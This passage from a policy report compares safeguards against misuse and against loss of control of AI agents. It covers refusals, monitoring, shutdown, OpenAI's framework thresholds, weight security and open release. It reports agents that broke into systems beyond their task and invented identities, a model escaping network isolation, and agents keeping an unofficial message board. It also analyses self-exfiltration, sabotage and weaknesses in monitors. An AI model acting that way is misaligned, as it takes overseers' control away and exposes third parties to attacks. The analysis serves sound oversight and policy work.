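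| Identity checks | Hardly | Human approval of risky actions | Only if the attacker isn't the one approving |
| Tiered access | A little | Monitoring | Yes |
| Account bans | Hardly | Ability to shut down | Yes, on the developer's own computers |

Refusals respond to what a user asks for. If a user asks an agent to build a website and the agent decides to break into a server along the way, there was no harmful request to refuse. Refusal training may still help if the model has learned that break-ins are off limits, whoever suggests them. OpenAI adds that safeguards against users can limit a misaligned model's use of "its own or another model's capabilities". For example, a second model may refuse an agent's request for help. However, developers remove most refusals when they test for dangerous abilities, so this protection is weakest in the kind of test that led to the July intrusion.

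Alongside refusals, OpenAI lists removing dangerous knowledge from the training data or the finished model. If that works, it helps equally with both problems, because the model cannot use knowledge it doesn't have.

**Filters** are separate programs that screen requests and answers. They can catch dangerous material regardless of who or what started the activity, but the July case showed that they cannot distinguish an attack the developer ordered from one nobody ordered.

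Developers also have to stop users from copying a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attackers who train a second model on the first one's output and then run it without safeguards. The first model's private reasoning is the most valuable material for them, so customers normally see only a summary of it. In an internal test, simulated attackers extracted this reasoning an average of 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra under its first safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. But hiding the reasoning makes it harder for customers to guard against loss of control. The reasoning is some of the best evidence that an agent is about to exceed its instructions, and customers who cannot see it have less evidence than OpenAI when supervising an agent.

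Identity checks, tiered access and bans are safeguards against users. Identity checks establish who a customer is, and tiered access reserves a model's riskiest abilities for trusted customers. Bans remove people who break the rules, as OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warns. None of these restrains a developer's own research agents, but tiered access does reduce the number of outside runs in which a customer's agent could go wrong.

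One exception is an agent that tries to become a customer. During a training task, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot service. An identity check at such a service might stop an agent that has no identity to show, although the agents in AISI's July test invented identities.

**Alignment training** has two aims in OpenAI's framework. "Value alignment" means the model avoids harm in new situations without being told to. "Instruction alignment" means it follows instructions, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out severe harm. A model with good values should refuse to help an attacker, but one that only follows instructions well will help unless the developer's instructions forbid it and take priority over the attacker's.

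**Narrow permissions** restrict which websites, passwords, files and memory an agent can use. They don't depend on the model's good behaviour, and they also limit the damage when an outsider hijacks a company's agent or an employee abuses one. They are useless against an attacker who rents a model and connects it to his own tools, because he decides what it can access.

Permissions are easiest to restrict during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. But employees need models that can do ordinary work, so OpenAI may give models in internal use access to more of the internet and of the company's messages, code and internal systems. It accepts that this raises the risk and relies more on alignment, system-level protections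 and real-time monitoring at that stage.

**Human approval** means that the software holds a risky action until a person agrees to it. It works against misuse only if the attacker isn't the person approving, so it can protect a company whose agent someone has hijacked, but not the victims of a criminal who runs an agent himself. It also takes a lot of staff time. If a company's agents propose 10,000 risky actions a day and each takes one minute to review, the company needs about 167 hours of review a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. OpenAI's framework therefore allows a monitoring program to choose which actions go to a person. It also suggests studies of whether the reviewers understand the warnings and act on them before serious harm occurs.

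Of the safeguards against the model, monitoring helps most with misuse, but a monitor needs different information for each problem. Detecting misuse requires looking for patterns across a customer's requests and accounts, while detecting an agent that exceeds its instructions requires information about the task and what the agent was allowed to do. OpenAI suggests testing monitors with people who pretend to be a hostile agent, or with a model trained to be one. Without such tests, an absence of alerts could mean either that the model is behaving well or that the monitor doesn't work.

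OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If a company spends 40 of every 100 units of computing power on running monitored models, the monitoring uses 8 more units, not 20. That is still a lot of computing power for a safeguard that customers never see, and a competitor could save money by going without it.

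Being able to shut down an agent helps with both problems as long as the model runs on the developer's computers. OpenAI says it can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own.

Most of the delay comes before the shutdown order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If everybody meets these targets, an agent could continue for about an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours for the Zero Energy network, so a shutdown after an hour might interrupt an attack that difficult, but probably not an easy one. Shutdown doesn't stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computers, so developers must also protect the weights.

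### Which thresholds trigger which list

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability. The requirements differ in a way that leaves loss of control less well covered than misuse:

| Ability | Level | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Hacking | High | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
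| AI self-improvement | High | Security controls |
| Any of the three | Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

Hacking is the only ability that triggers the misalignment list at High. OpenAI's reason is that a model that can get past sandboxes and monitoring could leave the company unable to track any other risk. This is a good reason, and the July intrusion supported it, but it leads to some strange results.

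OpenAI worries that rapid progress in AI self-improvement could outrun human oversight, yet for models at the High capability level in this area it requires only security controls, which mostly keep out thieves and hostile insiders. A model at the High level for hacking needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. The safeguards against misalignment, however, apply to internal use, even though a customer's agent can also exceed its instructions.

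The July tests exposed another ambiguity. A test with tens of thousands of agents is large in scale, but it isn't clear that a test counts as "deployment". OpenAI says it focused its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs because it considered those the riskiest. According to The Next Web, Pachocki said the company didn't monitor the escaped prototype because it had underestimated what the prototype could do. Safeguards that depend on a threshold won't take effect if the developer wrongly judges a model to be below it.

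The framework partly compensates through what OpenAI calls Research Categories, which are abilities that might lead to severe harm but that OpenAI doesn't yet think it can assess rigorously enough for formal thresholds. They include acting for long periods without human direction, self-replication and undermining safeguards. Because of the first, a model that reaches High in any tracked ability also needs a report on misalignment safeguards. This extends the reporting requirement to biology and self-improvement but doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be.

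So most of the abilities closest to loss of control are in the part of the framework with the weakest obligations. OpenAI formally tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that tests can measure it. In OpenAI's defence, a badly measured threshold may give false comfort. But a company that waits for good measurements can lose control of a model in the meantime. When OpenAI cannot measure an ability well, it could require the safeguards by default and relax them as its tests improve.

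### How OpenAI applied the Critical level to Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Its framework, read literally, required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes such safeguards only for the High level, so outsiders could not look up the Critical standard.

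OpenAI extended its new monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, whereas for other advanced models the monitoring covered training and tests. It required the strictest isolation for all work involving Astra. Work that already met the new requirements could continue, but a significant share stayed paused until staff had moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

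Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as "specified". If the requirements OpenAI wrote in August were the missing Critical standard, work that met them could continue under the framework, but OpenAI would have set the standard in the same weeks it needed to meet it. The August measures were probably better than a literal halt followed by a return to the old methods, but people could have predicted little about them from the published rule.

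By the time OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification and released GPT-6 Astra in September, it was guarding against both misuse by users and unauthorised action by the model. This went further than the framework, which has separate triggers for the two kinds of safeguard.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it appears not to have done so. The company said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, which The Next Web reported as a rewrite. At the start of December, the version of 15 April 2025 still seems to be the latest published.

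OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of the document. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many agents' skills. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries, and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

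The new approach had an early trial on 20 September, when a model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, a much stronger reaction than in June, when staff let a hacking test continue after an alert. But the company's leaders made that decision themselves, and no published rule required a pause after such an incident or set how long it should last.

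The Preparedness Framework's legal status adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI complies with SB 53 through its separate Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says it includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. These fines probably don't apply to commitments that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, and those commitments may include some of the protections for internal use that matter most for loss of control.

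### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also built their policies around thresholds for misuse, but they brought in safeguards against the model by different routes.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger security and stronger protection against misuse for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. For a model that could automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, it required stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate.

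The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, and others for automating AI research. It adds an exploratory section on misalignment, with levels that concern whether a model can understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. The main proposed safeguard for the lower level is automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, which works only while the reasoning reveals what the model will do.

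In these versions, OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment depended mainly on hacking ability, Anthropic's on the ability to do AI research, and Google DeepMind's on research ability and stealth. Google DeepMind's stealth levels are closest to the problem but probably the hardest to test, since a model good at hiding things may also hide that skill. OpenAI's trigger fits the July intrusion best, but it would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but trusted with the company's research, which Anthropic's might catch. A developer could reasonably use all of these triggers together, though they share a weakness with OpenAI's risk tiers, since they measure ability and not how often a model exceeds its instructions.

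### How the published frameworks scored

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve such policies against 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

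They also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, a figure they call the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |

The imbalance between the two problems appears here too. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. This is a particular weakness for loss of control, because a fixed list of dangers leaves out developments like the agents' unofficial message board at OpenAI.

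The governance scores are also relevant to the July tests, which nobody at OpenAI had both the knowledge and the authority to stop. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Any large company already knows how to arrange both, which is not true of reliable alignment.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in writing, so an 18% score doesn't show how safe a company is compared with an airline. A company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. They recorded whether a commitment was present but didn't assess its quality, and some of the scoring required judgement. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the report's co-authors, and others. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score no longer describes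 the policy in force.

The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is the hardest finding to dispute. A company might object that standards from nuclear power don't suit AI, but it is harder to object to a promise that a direct competitor has already made. SB 53 could make the problem worse, because if a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will prefer phrases such as "may consider" to specific promises, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

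### Does alignment make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the two kinds of safeguards partly conflict, because an AI system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a malicious user. Their argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, though they think a milder version of the conflict might exist today.

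Their argument runs as follows:

1. A very capable system whose goals differ from those of its designers may try to take power from people, because power is useful for almost any goal.
2. To prevent this, developers align the system with the goals of some group, such as its designers or users.
3. The aligned system then pursues whatever that group wants, including harmful aims.
4. If enough people control such a system, some of them will have harmful aims, and the system can carry those aims out on an enormous scale.
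5. A misaligned system would be less useful to these people, because they couldn't rely on it to follow a plan.
6. Other things being equal, better alignment therefore lowers the risk that AI takes over and raises the risk that somebody uses AI to do catastrophic harm.

The first step is disputed. One objection is that a moderate amount of power is enough for most purposes, so a system has no reason to seek more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this fails for goals without a natural end point, where more power always helps. Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits instead of a single goal. They reply that a highly capable system would still be able to plan, and that rewarded habits can include seeking power. The July agents provide some small-scale support for this reply, since OpenAI traced their probing and break-ins to behaviour that training had rewarded.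 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim to have proved the first step, and think that doing so would need extensive evidence.

The fifth step also has an important exception, which they acknowledge. A long campaign to seize a country needs a system that stays obedient for months, but an attack that has to succeed only once might not. A partly aligned system could therefore be too unreliable to control but still reliable enough to use in one catastrophic attack.

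#### Techniques that may worsen the conflict

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at two families of alignment techniques. In the first, the model learns from feedback. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as rewards in training. Constitutional AI works similarly, but an AI model supplies the feedback. Developers usually train for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes dangerous answers more useful and more accurate, while training for harmlessness discourages such answers. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

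The second family is representation engineering, in which developers find the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and then strengthen it. The same method can weaken the trait, so someone with access to a model's internals could use it to make the model deceptive.

How much a technique helps an attacker depends on the attacker's access to the model. Anyone who can use a model can try to get around its refusals with prompts. Training it on new feedback requires a service that lets customers modify the model, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which normally only the developer has. The conflict is therefore mildest when people can only prompt the model and most serious when they have its weights.

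#### The reply that models can refuse

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful users. An aligned model would then put the developer's intentions, which include not helping terrorists, ahead of the user's.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that harmlessness training helps counter misuse but doubt that it is enough. Attackers exploit the conflict between being helpful and being harmless, and no company had fully prevented this when they wrote. A small amount of further training can also remove refusals. They add that a model without training in helpfulness or honesty would arguably be much less dangerous in the first place.

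The last point is true but matters little in practice, because nobody would sell such a model. Their pessimism about defences may also be somewhat excessive. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% in OpenAI's test shows that a developer can sharply reduce one kind of attack within a few months. But the test measured the theft of hidden reasoning, not attempts to get dangerous help, and OpenAI ran it on its own model, so the improvement may not extend to refusals in general.

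The invented example earlier in this report, with 1 expected misuse event and 0.5 expected loss-of-control events, shows what people disagree about. Suppose better alignment training halves the rate of unauthorised actions but makes attackers 20% more likely to succeed. Refusals may or may not then stop 90% of the attacks.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Misuse events | Loss-of-control events |
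|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1 | 0.5 |
| After it, with no refusals | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| After it, with refusals that stop 90% of attacks | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| After it, but the attackers have their own copy and remove the refusals | 1.2 | 0.25 |

The conflict is real for a single technique, but a developer can more than offset it with other techniques as long as attackers have to use the developer's service. Once attackers have their own copy of the model, it no longer has the protection of refusals but is still more obedient.

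Shlegeris points out that refusals also do little about misuse by the people who run the company. Better alignment techniques make the model more dependable for those people, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is strongest in this case.

#### The escape in principle

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inevitable. Their most important way to avoid it is to change whose goals the system serves. The third step assumes that the system serves a limited group, whose members can use it against everyone else. If developers aligned it with the interests of every being that matters morally, nobody would be outside the group. The system would have to refuse to help a dictator for the same reason that it wouldn't seize power itself.

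They also suggest systems that follow learned habits without planning ahead, and systems whose goals have clear limits. Either kind might be less likely to seek power, without becoming more useful to people who want to use it for their own ambitions. The difficulty is as much commercial as technical, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from planning.

A related choice is whether a system's goals should change along with those of the people it serves. If they do, its owner can use it for a long campaign of harm and adjust the plan along the way. If they stay fixed, the system is less useful for such a campaign, but its goals may stop matching what people want as their wishes change, which is misalignment again. Fixed values would also make a model harder to correct if the developer got them wrong, and a model that firmly resists a corrupt chief executive might also resist an honest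 one who is trying to repair it.

Aligning a system with everyone has a similar problem, because somebody must decide what everyone's interests require when they conflict, and for now that would be the developer. A thief could also undo this alignment by retraining the stolen model to serve himself.

Governments and developers don't have to settle these questions before acting, because several safeguards avoid the conflict. Narrow permissions, monitoring and a working shutdown limit the harm an agent can do without making it more obedient to an attacker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves recommend such control methods, along with stronger resistance to manipulation and, above all, good governance. Better-aligned systems would still need these measures. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what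 they can understand.

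## Model weights, open release and defences outside the developer

Most of the safeguards described so far work only while a model runs on its developer's computers. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model elsewhere without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. People looking for a measure that helps with both misuse and loss of control therefore often start with securing the weights.

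An outsider who wants a closed model's weights has to steal them. A model could also send a copy of its own weights to a computer its developer doesn't know about, which is called self-exfiltration. In both cases the developer cannot shut the copy down.

### What a stolen copy is worth

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND argued for guarding weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, and the weights contain the result. GPT-4, then one of the best models, reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could have processed 100 million tokens, the budget AISI gives an agent in its simulated network attack, for under $500.

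Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. A leading model fills terabytes of storage, so a copy takes time to move and an alert security team may notice the transfer. Methods are much harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the same kind of analysis to this know-how behind better models. Methods are also harder to keep from AI agents, since a developer can let an agent do research without letting it read the weights, but the agent can hardly do that research without reading the methods.

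### Five levels of security

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each one should withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers; a log of every sensitive interaction |
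| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

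SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates at SL3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, others that nothing would seriously hinder a top state's best operation. RAND itself thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

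Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of a standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, wants the American government to lead the effort to reach SL5 and sets out a plan in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

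The main user Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a company close to automating AI research, which would use its most valuable models internally rather than to serve customers. Release-based rules miss these models, so a security standard for them would fill part of that gap, but only for companies that choose to adopt it.

### What companies and the EU Code promise now

Anthropic introduced its current level of protection, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two parts, one that makes the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and one that protects the weights. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the second part included limits on outgoing network traffic.

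The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve these protections. It recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plan for models that could automate AI research includes ambitious security research, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that two such projects had begun by 2 April 2026.

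OpenAI encrypts its weights, requires several people to approve sensitive access and limits the rate of that access. It also screens its staff and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default. Its public framework lists these measures but not the attackers they should withstand, so an outsider cannot place the company on RAND's scale.

Companies that sign the EU Code must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They also commit to keeping a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, encrypting the weights and hardening any software that can read them. To address insider threats, the Code lists background checks, staff training, sandboxes to keep models from copying themselves elsewhere, and checks of training data for tampering. A company may substitute other measures that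 achieve the same aims. The Code doesn't require a specific RAND security level (SL), but signatories must explain to the AI Office how far their measures match standards or guidance such as RAND's.

### An agent that already has a login

Passwords, locks and guards are meant to keep people out. An AI agent that works for the developer already has valid credentials and permission to run code, so a company could have excellent protection against thieves but very little against its own agents.

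Measures against human insiders come closer to serving both problems, but many of them depend on the insider being human. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff, with background checks, interviews with referees, confidentiality agreements and restrictions that continue after someone leaves. A model has no employment history to check or career to lose. The closest equivalent to a background check is a behaviour test, which can miss a rare fault even over hundreds of runs.

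Requiring a second person's approval carries over better to loss of control, if the second approver is independent. A copy of the same model is not independent because it always shares the original's hidden faults, which is rare between two employees.

How sophisticated the insider is also matters. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which covered "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. A capable agent that can read the company's code and test thousands of ideas a day looks more like a sophisticated insider than a basic one.

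Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned AI "a distinct form of insider threat" and argue that the defences against it substantially overlap with those against states. Their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. The argument for overlap is convincing for self-exfiltration. In their design, the weights stay in small enclaves where only approved and signed code can run, while AI models carry out research experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves. A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if the other defences fail.

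Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes. A thief or an AI agent could copy them out in about five and a half hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. If the hardware allows only 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy takes about 231 days. The limit works whoever does the copying, so it is one of the few measures that treat both problems identically. RAND's experts disagreed about its drawbacks, though, and some thought such limits would badly disrupt legitimate work.

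The same limit does almost nothing to stop an agent that attacks while its model stays on the developer's servers. A 10-kilobyte command passes through the slower connection in a tenth of a second, and the July agents did their damage with commands and small programs while their models stayed at OpenAI. Complete isolation from the internet would have stopped them, and the SL5 draft requires it for development and internal use. But a company can't serve customers over an isolated network, so agents that work for the public need permissions and monitoring instead.

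Sabotage is even harder to guard against, because the agent doesn't need to send anything out. An agent that writes the next model's training code could introduce a flaw while doing its assigned work. Anthropic recommends dividing up agents' access, reviewing their code and monitoring what they do. It also plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". If the AI that reads the logs is a copy of the one that wrote the code, the developer is again relying on a model to check itself.

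Stronger security can make one part of the loss-of-control problem worse, because sealed facilities and short lists of cleared staff leave fewer people who could notice that a model is misbehaving or that an executive is misusing it. Anthropic partly addresses this by recommending controls on everyone with privileged access, including the chief executive. A developer would still have to let some outsiders in to check, despite the security risk they pose.

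### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

Some developers put their weights online for anyone to download. RAND notes that guarding individual copies of such a model no longer has any value. Publication also ends most of the developer's other powers over the model, which affects dual-use risks and loss of control differently.

| Power the developer loses | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
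|---|---|---|
| Recall | Attackers keep their copies | Nobody can withdraw a faulty version everywhere |
| Monitoring | The developer no longer sees suspicious requests | Each operator has to watch its own agents |
| Account bans | Attackers need no account | Little change |
| Shutdown | Attackers won't stop their own copies | Operators can stop the copies they run, but nobody can stop them all |

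Open release undermines safeguards against misuse more completely than those against loss of control. An attacker who downloads a model has no reason to monitor it or switch it off, and can remove its refusals. Licences are a weak substitute for these safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers had used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

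When a model's weights are open, much of the power to prevent loss of control passes to whoever runs it, and most operators want their agents to behave. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can limit the model's permissions and stop it at any time. It can also read the model's full reasoning, which customers of a closed model normally cannot, so in these respects it has more control than it would as a customer. Using that control well depends on the operator's staff, and a small business may have nobody who could do what OpenAI's security team failed to do in June.

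Open release also makes accidents more likely. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by retraining it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to show the change. The result is a misaligned model that its operator believes is safe. When somebody discovers a fault, the developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

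Open release also makes self-exfiltration partly unnecessary. An agent trying to run more copies of an open model would have to find computers to run them on, but would not have to steal the weights.

### What openness adds

Outside researchers can study an open model's internals, retrain it and publish what they find without the developer's permission. This helps research on loss of control, because the developer of a closed model decides which outsiders may examine it and for how long. But the weights alone don't show how a model came to behave as it does. OpenAI could trace the July agents' behaviour to rewards in training because it had the training records. Developers of open models often withhold theirs, which is why Özcan and colleagues avoid the term "open source".

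Open release also spreads power. If only three companies had highly capable models, their executives and the governments above them would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, which is the second kind of misuse that Shlegeris describes. Open models give smaller countries, companies and citizens an alternative that nobody can switch off. A government would find such a model hard to take away, whether from criminals or from its opponents.

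Özcan and colleagues cite large estimated economic benefits from open science and open-source software, but they acknowledge that few studies measure the benefits of advanced open models themselves. They do show that open models are widely used, reporting that the Hugging Face platform hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025.

They propose making release depend on demonstrated safety, with more openness for models whose risks are low or well controlled. This is sensible because a developer that waits too long can still publish the weights later, but published weights can't be taken back. The tests would have to cover the model with its refusals removed, since attackers will use that version.

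One developer's caution has little effect if another publishes an equivalent model, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. A tiered system therefore needs most of the leading open developers, across several countries, to take part. Otherwise, a cautious developer delays the spread of a capability only until a competitor matches it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the delay at about four months in May 2026. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months on hacking tasks. Özcan and colleagues used Epoch AI's older estimate, from 2024, of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The estimates use different methods, so they don't measure precisely how much the delay has shrunk, but a policy built around a delay of one or two years is out of date.

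These figures are averages over tests. An open model may match a closed one on a benchmark but do worse in a long attack on a real company, so the dangerous ability may arrive later than the score suggests. An attacker who steals a closed model's weights faces no lag, so one purpose of weight security is to preserve it.

The EU Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. But the same commitment includes the measures against self-exfiltration and sabotage, so they stop applying too. Given Epoch AI's figure for the lag, a closed model could lose this protection about four months after release, while thousands of its agents still have access to a company's code. The Code's separate commitment to safety measures continues to apply, but it would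 be better to limit the exemption to theft.

### Defences that don't depend on who is attacking

If dangerous abilities reach the public within months, some of the protection has to come from the places that attackers would target. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this downstream defence against malicious users. Much of it works equally well against an AI agent that attacks without being told to, because neither the agent nor a criminal can exploit a flaw that has been repaired.

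Fixing known flaws faster is the clearest example. RAND's 2024 report describes criminals who attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012, and reportedly made $5.9 million. The attackers who breached the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in outdated software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier. The July agents also used a known flaw of this kind.

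Faster repairs don't protect against undiscovered flaws, which the July agents also used. Defenders can search for these flaws first by using the same models on their own software. The work then falls on the software's maintainers, often volunteers, who may receive more reports than they can handle. Maintainers can also block attacks themselves, as one did in AISI's July test by refusing the malicious code.

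In biology, access to physical materials can also be controlled. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Someone with a stolen model, an open model or no model at all faces the same check, and so would an agent that placed an order by itself. Screening has to cover both the buyer and the sequence, because agents in AISI's test invented identities when it helped with their task. It also has to cover nearly every supplier, or a buyer refused by one company will go to another. Even then, comparing orders with known threats may miss a new one.

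Hacking has no equivalent material to control, apart from computing power. The largest open models need expensive machines that most people would have to rent, so a rental company could suspend the account of a criminal customer or a runaway copy of a model once somebody identified it. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, and they keep improving.

Hospitals, volunteer software maintainers and DNA suppliers would have to pay for these outside defences, even though AI developers create the risks and profit from them. This is a reason to fund the defences with public money or a levy on developers rather than go without them.

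### Toner's case for using the lag

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use the time before a new AI ability becomes common to strengthen society's defences. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In her account, the first model with a given ability is very expensive, so only a few companies have it, but the cost of matching it falls quickly and a great many people can soon do so. She argues that preventing this spread permanently would require ever more intrusive control over computers and software.

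The benefit of a four-to-seven-month buffer depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new closed model can exploit certain flaws, and defenders learn of them on the day it comes out. If administrators repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every *h* months, the share still vulnerable after *t* months is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). The repair speeds in the table are invented.

| Time to repair half the remaining machines | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
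|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A well-run technology company might be in the first row, while a hospital with old equipment could easily be in the last and would gain little from the buffer. Speeding up repairs helps far more than lengthening the delay. At a half-life of three months, the 30 days of early government access under Order 14409 would lower the exposed share from 40% to 31% if officials passed the findings on to defenders at once. Cutting the half-life from three months to one would lower it to 6% without any extra time.

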